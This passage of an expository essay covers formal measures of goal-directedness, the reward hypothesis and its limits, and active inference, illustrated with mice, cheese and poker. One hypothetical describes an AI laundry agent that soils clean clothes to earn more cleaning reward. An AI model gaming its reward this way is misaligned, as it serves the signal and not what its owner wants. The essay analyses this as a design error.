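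A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. They also describe a signed variant, which is negative if the policy has a lower expected utility than random choice. The unsigned score seems right for testing whether the cheese matters to the mouse at all, and the signed one for testing whether the mouse is trying to get it.

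Choosing β separately for each utility function also stops the scale of the utilities from affecting the result. Suppose we fixed β at 1 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Its moves would have an average log probability of −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with +2 and −2, so it would look more goal-directed only because we had doubled the utilities. If β can vary, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

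MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the policy choose more of its actions at random. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction, and measured a policy that was optimal for each version. The score for the intended goal fell as the task got easier, even though every policy was optimal. When many policies do well, success is weak evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal, so even an optimal policy can score low. A policy that is far from optimal can also score well above zero.

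If we don't know the goal, we can search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. The class has to exclude some functions, because any policy that never randomises is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over outcomes, such as the mouse's position, rather than actions. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera propose measuring whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. This measure is easier to compute.

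### Must an agent act optimally, given its beliefs?

Neither MEG nor the earlier method in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) requires optimal action. *Agents and Devices* compares two explanations of how a triangle moves around a small maze. If the triangle is a device, a fixed rule determines its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of four coloured balloons, and at each step it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The method starts with even odds on the two explanations and updates them by Bayes' rule, allowing ε to take any value from 0 to 1.

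One triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36. The odds still favoured an agent by about 100,000 to 1, because no simple set of reactions would have got it there. A triangle that ran in circles counted as a device, and so did one that followed the walls, though the wall-follower's classification is open to question because none of the listed goals involved walls. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent only if agents were allowed to change goals.

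Orseau and colleagues calculated a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device rather than an agent. That figure is misleading because neither explanation predicted the triangle's moves as well as giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. Their method compares the two explanations with each other, whereas MEG compares one with chance. They also steered the triangle themselves, so any purpose behind its path was theirs.

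The two methods differ in how they treat mistakes. Suppose a mouse can enter a tunnel with a lot of cheese, one with slightly less, or one with a cat. Orseau and colleagues' agent would make the two wrong choices equally often. A soft-optimal agent would quite often choose the tunnel with slightly less cheese but hardly ever the one with the cat, which is more like what real animals do.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require optimal action, but only given the system's beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent must act without seeing everything relevant. They assume we know how the system works inside, and look for a way to interpret each internal state as a set of beliefs. An interpretation is acceptable if new information changes the beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, and if the system always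 takes the best action for its supposed goal given those beliefs. Because the beliefs can be false, the system may still do badly in the real world.

Two mice that both reach the cheese 80% of the time illustrate the difference. The first always goes where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is wrong one time in five. The second smells the cheese correctly but goes the wrong way one time in five. The first could qualify as an agent with the goal of getting cheese, while the second could not if cheese is its only goal. MEG can also distinguish them if we add what the mouse smells to the causal model. The first mouse then scores 0.69, because it always takes the best action given the smell, and the second still scores 0.19.

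Biehl and Virgo offer this as one possible notion of an agent and don't argue that all agents are rational. Requiring exact Bayesian updating would probably exclude every real animal.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) look only at a system's outward behaviour. They interpret the system by attributing to it an environment it believes it is in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would make success more likely in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, because we can always attribute to it an environment in which nothing it does affects success.

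A more informative question is when a goal has only one optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy can be the only optimal one for some goal if and only if it never randomises. A policy that randomises is a mixture of policies that don't, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it. Conversely, for any policy that doesn't randomise, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. The 0.8 mouse's policy may therefore be optimal for some goal, but it can't be the only optimal one.

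This changes if the agent has limited abilities. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), an agent can be optimal within a restricted class of policies, such as those that need no memory. The paper's example is a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. In a simple form of the puzzle, a driver must leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always leaves, she takes the first exit, and if she never leaves, she misses both. If she leaves with probability q at each exit, she succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2. Flipping a coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy without memory.

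McGregor and colleagues regard their result about policies that never randomise as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. If every simple device follows the uniquely best policy for some goal, being optimal for a goal can't distinguish agents from devices. But Orseau and colleagues ask which explanation predicts better, and they consider only a few goals or give less weight to complicated ones. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't rank interpretations, and that it will rarely help to suppose a system believes it must do exactly what it does. Their challenge therefore seems to succeed only against a test that allows any goal.

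### Fine distinctions, missing cheese and other mice

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse in a corridor with one piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something with the same proteins, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now, or want to claim it and eat it later. All these goals predict the same behaviour in that corridor.

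Further tests, such as offering the mouse two kinds of cheese or feeding it first, can separate many of these. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues also helps when one goal serves another. If getting the cheese is the only link between the mouse's movements and its hunger, the mouse scores at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. We can therefore find evidence that it is after the cheese without first settling what it wants the cheese for. But we could draw endless distinctions between goals, and no experiment will test them all. A claim about a goal is best understood as a claim that one description predicts behaviour better than certain others.

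Another objection concerns a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so every policy is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero in such cases, so a mouse that searches every corner scores the same as one that wanders about. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They make the same point about a stone that can't move and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

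A score of zero is reasonable if it means "no evidence", which is how MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading a low score. But the knight looking for the Holy Grail would score zero for finding it, even though his behaviour provides plenty of evidence of what he is looking for. To count that evidence, we need to model the world as he believes it to be, with a Grail in it. The methods of Biehl and Virgo and of McGregor and colleagues allow this, but we then have to work out his beliefs as well as his goal.

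The third difficulty arises when two mice compete for the same cheese, because each one's best move depends on what the other will do. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The causal model then contains a loop, which the standard method doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways round this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

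This shows that the score can be hard to compute, not that there is nothing to measure. We can also treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment if the second mouse's policy stays fixed. That would work for a single encounter but not for two mice that keep adapting to each other.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reflects the relation between a system and the model we use to describe it. That seems right, but it doesn't make the score a matter of taste. Anyone who uses the same variables and utility function will find that the 0.8 mouse scores 0.19, just as everyone who measures a train's speed against the same reference point should get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

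### Good planners and bad planners

Beliefs, goals and competence all affect behaviour and can be hard to separate. Suppose you need at least one message to reach a friend, and your first almost certainly arrived. Your next action matters only if that message failed, so you should act as if you knew it had. An observer using McGregor and colleagues' method may then attribute to you the belief that it failed, although you think it probably arrived.

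Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this ambiguity goes. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. A perfect planner finds the best policy, while a human planner has biases and makes mistakes. We observe only the policy and have to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

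Their example is a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could have. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means matching his bet so that they compare cards. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she is almost certainly ahead. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has persuaded her that he has the better hand. Opposite goals can therefore explain the same call if, judged by the cards, Alice is a good planner in the first case and a bad one in the second.

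We can construct such a pair for any behaviour. Take a mouse that always goes to the cheese:

| | Reward for cheese | Reward for no cheese | How the planner chooses | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner that wants cheese | +1 | −1 | Highest reward | Goes to the cheese |
| Bad planner that hates cheese | −1 | +1 | Lowest reward | Goes to the cheese |

The two will behave identically in every maze, so observing the mouse in more mazes won't help tell them apart. Likewise, changing the sign of both β and the utility in the soft-optimal formula leaves every probability unchanged. The signed version of MEG therefore distinguishes pursuit from avoidance only under the assumption that agents do better than chance at getting what they want.

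Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle the matter, because describing the bad planner and its reversed goal takes only slightly more information than describing the good planner and its goal. Some trivial explanations are also about as simple as any can be, such as a planner that ignores reward and always produces the observed policy, or a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does. A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated, since it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

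Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing what people want. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. One such assumption is that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which seems safe. A mouse that hated cheese and always ended up with it would have to be as good at finding cheese as one that loved it, and it is hard to see how evolution or training would produce such an animal. Smaller errors are harder to deal with. The 0.8 mouse may be careless, or it may like to look at the other end of the corridor now and then, and we can't tell which just by assuming that it does better than chance.

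The other solution is to examine how Alice decides. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she is after Bob. But we'd need to know that the quantity in her brain is an estimate of her chance of winning, and we can't observe directly what a quantity in the brain represents.

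Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals will reveal its goals in general, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading goals directly from weights, but it doesn't show that a closer analysis of what the networks compute would fail.

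### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

A goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may not in another. *Discovering agents* deals with this by defining an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. On this definition, a policy that has stopped learning is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is. The definition is useful but may be too strict. A mouse that could no longer learn might still go to the cheese from anywhere in a familiar maze, and that seems enough for having a goal.

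Even if we know a system's goal and it always acts optimally, we may not be able to predict what it will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how well each works for its present patients, two fifths of whom have a certain blood pressure. Doctors then start giving everyone a second drug that produces this blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease, either of which the system might have learned:

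| | Good outcomes now | After the second drug, by model A | After the second drug, by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Treatment 1 | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Both models fit everything observed so far, and under both the system now prefers treatment 1. With the second drug, a system that has learned model A will stay with treatment 1, while one that has learned model B will switch to treatment 0. The models differ on the three fifths of patients who have never had that blood pressure, and no amount of data about current patients will show which model the system has learned.

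Bellot and colleagues also prove when we can rule a choice out. Prediction is easier if the new condition was already common. Suppose nine in ten patients already had the blood pressure in question whichever treatment they received, and that seven in ten both had it and did well on treatment 1, compared with three in ten on treatment 0. Even if the remaining tenth would all do badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0, treatment 1 would succeed in seven in ten patients and treatment 0 in only four in ten. An optimal system will therefore choose treatment 1, whichever model it has learned. A system that only does better than chance, like the 0.8 mouse, might still choose treatment 0 some of the time.

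## Which goals can be written as reward maximisation

To score the mouse's behaviour, we first had to write its goal as numbers attached to outcomes. Reinforcement learning requires a reward at every step, and many people in the field think any goal can be written this way. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

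Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish the reward hypothesis from a later claim about intelligence, known as reward-is-enough, which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made in 2021. A squirrel that stores nuts has to see, remember, move and deal with other squirrels. Silver and colleagues think we can understand all these abilities as helping to maximise one reward, such as relief from hunger.

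Either claim could be true without the other. Reward might have produced human intelligence even if some human goals can't be written as a sum of rewards. And even if every goal could be written that way, the pursuit of reward might not explain how people came to see or talk.

### A reward for any fixed behaviour

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the reward hypothesis is trivially true on one reading. For any policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation, we can define a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. The policy then earns +1 at every step, which adds up to a return of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. No policy can earn more, and any policy that departs from it in a situation the agent actually meets earns less.

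Every fixed policy maximises some reward, because we can define a reward for doing whatever the policy does. A mouse that always walks away from cheese maximises a reward for walking away from cheese, and a thermostat stuck at 20° maximises a reward for being stuck. We copied these rewards from the behaviour, so we can't use them to predict anything we hadn't already observed. Having such a reward also can't distinguish purposive systems from the rest, since every fixed policy has one.

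Requiring a reward that only the system's own policy maximises doesn't help. The stuck thermostat would meet this requirement, and the 0.8 mouse would fail it because a policy that randomises is never the only optimal one.

The hypothesis becomes more interesting if a goal has to rank behaviours and not just pick out the best one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. An agent that walks into the fire and an agent that stays at the start both fail to reach the goal, but walking into the fire is much worse. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that nobody finds the best policy in a complicated task, so a reward function is useful only if it ranks the imperfect policies correctly. Most purposive agents are imperfect, so the ranking matters for them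 as well.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, such as smelling cheese on the left, going left, and tasting cheese. A lottery gives each possible history a probability. The preferences do not depend on any particular environment. An environment and a policy together produce a lottery over histories, and one policy is better than another if the agent prefers the first policy's lottery at every history length beyond some point.

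The first four conditions below come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of them the agent prefers |
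| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

The first four axioms let us turn preferences into numbers. Suppose a mouse likes cheese best, then a crust, then nothing, and we give cheese a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the mouse is indifferent between a guaranteed crust and a 60% chance of cheese with a 40% chance of nothing, the crust has a utility of 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the utility of any lottery is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

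We can already define a reward for each step as the utility of the history after it minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them requires remembering everything that has happened. The standard reward in reinforcement learning, by contrast, is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

The fifth condition closes this gap. Write t·A for the history that begins with step t and continues with A. The condition is then

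$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. If a minute's wait has a factor of 0.9, it shrinks the difference between cheese and crust from 0.4 to 0.36, and it must shrink every other difference by a tenth as well. Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. If we write r(t) for the utility of the single step t, the equation becomes

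$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

If we apply the same equation to each step of A in turn, we get r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the ordinary return except that the discount may vary from step to step. Conversely, preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five conditions. Bowling and colleagues therefore prove that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet the five conditions.

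Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier reached similar results through a series of increasingly strong conditions. The weakest is that the past should not affect which of two futures is better. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows, which can be greater than 1. A hiker might meet a friend, for example, and find every later view twice as good. A stronger condition fixes all the multipliers at 1, so the rewards simply add up. Under the strongest condition, the reward for a step is just the increase in the value of the agent's situation. This suits goals like winning at chess, where only the final position counts, but not diving, where the judges score the whole movement.

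### Incomparable values, absolute priorities and coin tosses

Few people object to transitivity, since a goal that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A gives no guidance on which of the three to choose. The other three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are more controversial.

Completeness fails for someone who has two goals and no way to compare them. Suppose a woman can train as a violinist or as a doctor, and finds neither career better. She might simply be indifferent, but then an extra £100 a year for the violinist would settle the matter. If it doesn't, she has no preference between the careers, which is different from valuing them equally. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take up the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of such cases, and mention happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. They don't reject rewards.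 They recommend knowing what a reward function forces us to assume, and being open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints, logical formulas and open-ended goals. (Active inference uses another, a probability distribution over outcomes.)

The woman will presumably choose a career eventually, and we could find a reward function that fits her choice, but it would contain a comparison she never made. Completeness is also demanding for simpler creatures. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps, and a mouse does not rank every pair of them.

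Continuity fails for absolute priorities, such as those of a ferry captain who puts her passengers' lives first and cares about the timetable only when their safety is equal. She prefers arriving safely on time to arriving safely an hour late, and prefers arriving late to losing a passenger. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as arriving late. But she would refuse any gamble with even the slightest chance of a death, and without that chance she would be certain to arrive on time, which she prefers to arriving late. So no gamble is exactly as good as arriving late.

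A large penalty only approximates the captain's goal. If being on time is worth 1, being late 0 and losing a passenger −1,000,000, a reward maximiser will accept a risk of death below about one in a million to be on time. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward reproduces a strict order of priority between two rewards, except in degenerate cases such as when the two always agree. Their result is about ranking all policies. In a task with finitely many situations and actions, a large enough penalty will still rank the captain's favourite policy first, and the ranking errors will be among the policies below it.

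People may not have absolute priorities in practice. A captain who leaves the harbour accepts a tiny risk to her passengers to get them across. Still, an agent could have an absolute priority, and it would be odd to say it had no purpose because its priorities were too strict. We could represent its goal with a list of numbers instead of a single number, comparing the first numbers and moving on to the second only if the first are tied.

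Some ideas of fairness violate independence. Suppose a mother has one sweet and two children, Ann and Ben. She thinks it equally good for either child to have it, but would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Independence implies that replacing one outcome of the toss with an equally good outcome makes the toss no better or worse. If Ann getting the sweet is replaced with Ben getting it, Ben gets the sweet however the coin lands. The toss should therefore be no better than giving the sweet to Ben, but the mother prefers the toss.

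The usual reply is that we have described the outcomes too coarsely. "Ben gets the sweet after a fair toss" is a different history from "Ben gets the sweet because his mother picked him", and if she values the first more highly, she no longer violates independence. This seems right for the coin, because we can say in advance what about the toss matters to her. But if we may redescribe outcomes after every choice that violates independence, no preference will count as a violation, and we are again copying the reward from behaviour. The reply also works only if the history records the toss. If the mother randomises in her head and the history records only who got the sweet, any reward that makes her random choice optimal also makes it optimal to favour Ben every time.

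Another challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan mention it too. In one version, many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No utilities can produce both choices, because the first requires 0.11 u(£1m) to be greater than 0.10 u(£5m) + 0.01 u(£0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Some people change one of their answers when they see this, so the pattern may be a mistake about how to pursue a goal. Others keep both answers, and for them the pattern looks more like part of the goal.

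Engineering goals that include a limit can violate the same condition. Suppose a firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average emissions below a cap. It prefers a modest plan that meets the cap to a lucrative one that exceeds it. If each plan is mixed half and half with a very clean plan, both mixtures meet the cap, and the firm's preference reverses in favour of the mixture containing the lucrative plan. Bowling and colleagues give a similar small example and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

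### Goals that depend on the past

Some goals meet all four of the older conditions and still can't be written as a Markov reward. The simplest case that Abel and colleagues found needs only two situations. Suppose a mouse alternates between two rooms. In each room it can leave by the left or right door, and both doors lead to the other room. The task is to be consistent, either by going left in both rooms or by going right in both. (In the original version the mouse would have to take a different action in each room, which is the same problem with the doors of one room relabelled.)

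Let L₁ be the total discounted reward that the mouse gets in room 1 if it always goes left there, and R₁ the total if it always goes right. Define L₂ and R₂ in the same way for room 2. The doors don't affect where the mouse goes next, so the value of a policy is just the sum of one number for each room. Suppose both consistent policies are optimal, with value V:

$$L_1 + L_2 = V, \qquad R_1 + R_2 = V$$

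Adding these equations and rearranging gives

$$(L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2) = 2V$$

The two brackets are the values of the two mixed policies. Neither can exceed V, the highest value of any policy. Since they add up to 2V, both must equal V. Therefore, any Markov reward that makes both consistent policies optimal also makes both mixed policies optimal.

Letting one consistent policy be better than the other doesn't help. For "left, left" to beat "left, right", L₂ must be greater than R₂, but for "right, right" to beat "right, left", R₂ must be greater than L₂, and these can't both be true.

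Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition. After a left turn in room 1, the mouse should prefer left in room 2, and after a right turn it should prefer right. But γ(t) can only shrink the difference between two futures or reduce it to zero, so it can't reverse their order.

The mouse's goal of using matching doors in the two rooms is an ordinary one. A driver on an empty island might not care which side of the road she drives on, as long as she always keeps to the same side. If we give the mouse a memory, so that its situation in room 2 includes the door it used in room 1, we can reward it with +1 for using the matching door. So the example refutes the claim that every goal can be written as a reward for the latest step in a given description of the world, but not the same claim for richer descriptions.

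Such failures also occur in randomly drawn cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. They used linear programming to check whether some Markov reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the proportion without one rose when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for attributing purpose, because we usually want to say that an animal has the same goal in different mazes.

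Attitudes to risk also depend on the past. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a squirrel that needs four nuts to survive the night should take the guaranteed five. Its preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, with a utility of 1 for four nuts or more and 0 for fewer. The value of the next nut then depends on how many the squirrel already has, so a reward based only on the latest nut will misstate that value. Again, including the number of stored nuts in the description of the situation solves the problem.

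Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal that depends on what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. For a given maze, a designer could penalise the agent for entering any room with no way back. Those penalties would be wrong if someone opened a new door that led from one of those rooms back to the start.

### Several drives and one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disagree with Silver and colleagues and argue that intelligence requires several rewards, which the agent keeps separate. Their mathematical point is that some compromises never have the highest weighted sum of rewards, whatever the weights. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places. The first provides 10 units of food and no water, the second 10 units of water and no food, and the third 4 units of each. If we give food a weight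 of w and water a weight of 1 − w, the third place always scores 4, while one of the other two always scores at least 5. So no weighting gives the third place the highest score, although it is the only one where an animal that needs both every day will survive.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but we could get a single number in other ways, such as scoring each day by whichever of food and water is scarcer, or making the reward for food depend on how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't be combined into a single signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. That doesn't seem to follow, since a reward function could include a large immediate penalty for pain and a slowly growing one for hunger.

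The biological evidence is better understood as evidence about the mechanisms animals use to pursue goals. An animal has separate systems for hunger, thirst, social contact and sex, and several for salt alone, including taste receptors and detectors of salt concentration in the blood. Evolution favours reproduction, but the animal need not represent reproduction as a goal. Separate signals are also useful because an animal that has learned where food and water are can head for the water as soon as it becomes thirsty. A learner that has received only the sum of these signals has no record of which part came from water.

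### Intelligence defined by reward

Reward also appears in a well-known definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, sum up psychologists' definitions as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They accept that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence.

To test an agent on many goals, one has to tell it what each goal is. Building a goal in would limit the agent to that goal, and explaining it in words assumes too much, since this hardly works even with a dog. Legg and Hutter use reward instead. Their measure is

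$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, V is the expected total reward of policy π in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum covers all environments that a computer could produce, provided the total reward in each is bounded (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). Simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000, so losing 0.001 of reward in the first lowers the score by more than gaining 1 in the second raises it. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no real computer could run, has the highest score. The measure itself can't be calculated exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

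The measure works only if the agent wants the reward. A brilliant agent indifferent to the reward would score badly, just as a chess champion might play carelessly for a prize of marbles. The definition therefore describes how well an agent pursues goals that someone else has set, but not what it is for the agent to have a goal.

Chen (2026) makes a similar point about comparing people with AI systems in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. A program may be built to get the highest score in a puzzle game, while a person may give up some points to have fun, so their scores aren't directly comparable. We can't compare their internal rewards either, because nobody knows how to measure a person's.

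Some of Chen's other objections to defining intelligence as reward maximisation are weaker. One is that the definition favours greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two. But the hypothesis is about the sum of rewards over time, not just the next one. If waiting takes 15 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, two marshmallows later are worth 1.72 marshmallows now, so a reward maximiser waits.

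Chen gives the example of an AI agent that gets a reward for cleaning dirty clothes. It might soil clean clothes so that it can wash them again. Chen concludes that maximising reward differs from what we ordinarily mean by intelligence, since the agent ignores everything but the reward.

The agent isn't obviously stupid, though. If it gets +1 for each shirt it cleans and loses nothing for soiling one, washing the same shirt ten times earns ten times as much as washing it once. The designer made the mistake, because they wanted clean clothes but rewarded cleaning. For goals where only the result matters, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a kind of reward that would here depend on improvements in the state of the clothes. It would give +1 for cleaning a shirt and −1 for soiling it. Soiling and rewashing a shirt would then earn nothing overall, or slightly less than nothing if later rewards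 count for less. The example shows that a designer can easily choose a reward that doesn't match the goal, and that an agent can be good at maximising reward without being any use to its owner. It doesn't show that the goal can't be correctly written as a reward.

Chen treats Legg and Hutter's definition separately, as one of several that equate intelligence with adapting to environments, and objects that it would include bacteria and tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and high pressure. This objection seems stronger against defining intelligence as adaptation in general than against Legg and Hutter's formula. A tardigrade would score low on the formula because, although it can survive in many places, it can't learn to earn whatever reward an examiner chooses. Chen proposes that intelligence combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. This seems to reintroduce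 goals, because whether an outcome benefits an agent depends on what the agent wants or needs.

### Whether the agent has the goal

All the theorems about rewards start with a goal that someone has already specified, as a set of preferences or a ranking of policies. We can use them to work out whether a reward function can represent that goal, but not whether a particular mouse, person or program has it. A mouse that always finds its cheese under a lamp maximises a reward for reaching the cheese, but also one for reaching the lamp.

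Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, an agent they assume will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Their theorems are about whether Alice can find a reward that conveys her task to Bob. Abel and colleagues leave for later work how reward affects Bob's learning and whether it could produce the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine whether real trained systems pursue their reward.

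The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply by drawing the same distinction between having a goal and how one behaves in pursuing it, as with the boy who gives the wrong change at his lemonade stand. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but if odd choices never count against the claim that someone's underlying preferences meet the five conditions, we need some other evidence that they do.

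According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the 2016 essay *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton borrows Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when it is useful for an observer to understand it as having one, so he does not treat having a goal as a purely mathematical matter. On this view, the reward we copied from a stuck thermostat's behaviour does not give the thermostat a goal, because it adds nothing to our understanding.

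## Whether minimising prediction error can supply goals

Active inference is an attempt to explain goal-directed behaviour without reward. On this theory, a mouse goes to the cheese because it expects to have cheese and acts to make that expectation come true. If this explanation worked for every goal, we could perhaps define having a goal as minimising prediction error. The main difficulty is that an animal can make its sensations easy to predict in ways that do it no good.

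### Surprise and free energy

To calculate the surprise of an observation o, −ln P(o), exactly, the system would have to consider every hidden cause that could have produced the observation, which is usually too much work. Free energy is easier to calculate. If s is the hidden cause and Q(s) is the system's present belief about it, then

$$F = \sum_s Q(s)\,[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o, s)] = -\ln P(o) + D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)]$$

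The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate it for distributions Q and P, we add up Q ln(Q/P) over all possibilities. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

Suppose a mouse believes there is a 0.1 probability that a cat is nearby, and then hears a rustle. Its model gives a rustle a probability of 0.8 if there is a cat and 0.2 if there isn't. The overall probability of a rustle is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the surprise is 1.35. If the mouse doesn't change its belief, its free energy is 1.47. If it follows Bayes' theorem and raises the probability of a cat to 0.31, its free energy falls to 1.35, which is the lowest value a change of belief can achieve.

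To get below 1.35, the mouse has to change what it hears. Silence has a surprise of only 0.30. The mouse can get silence by running into a burrow, but also by blocking its ears while the cat walks up.

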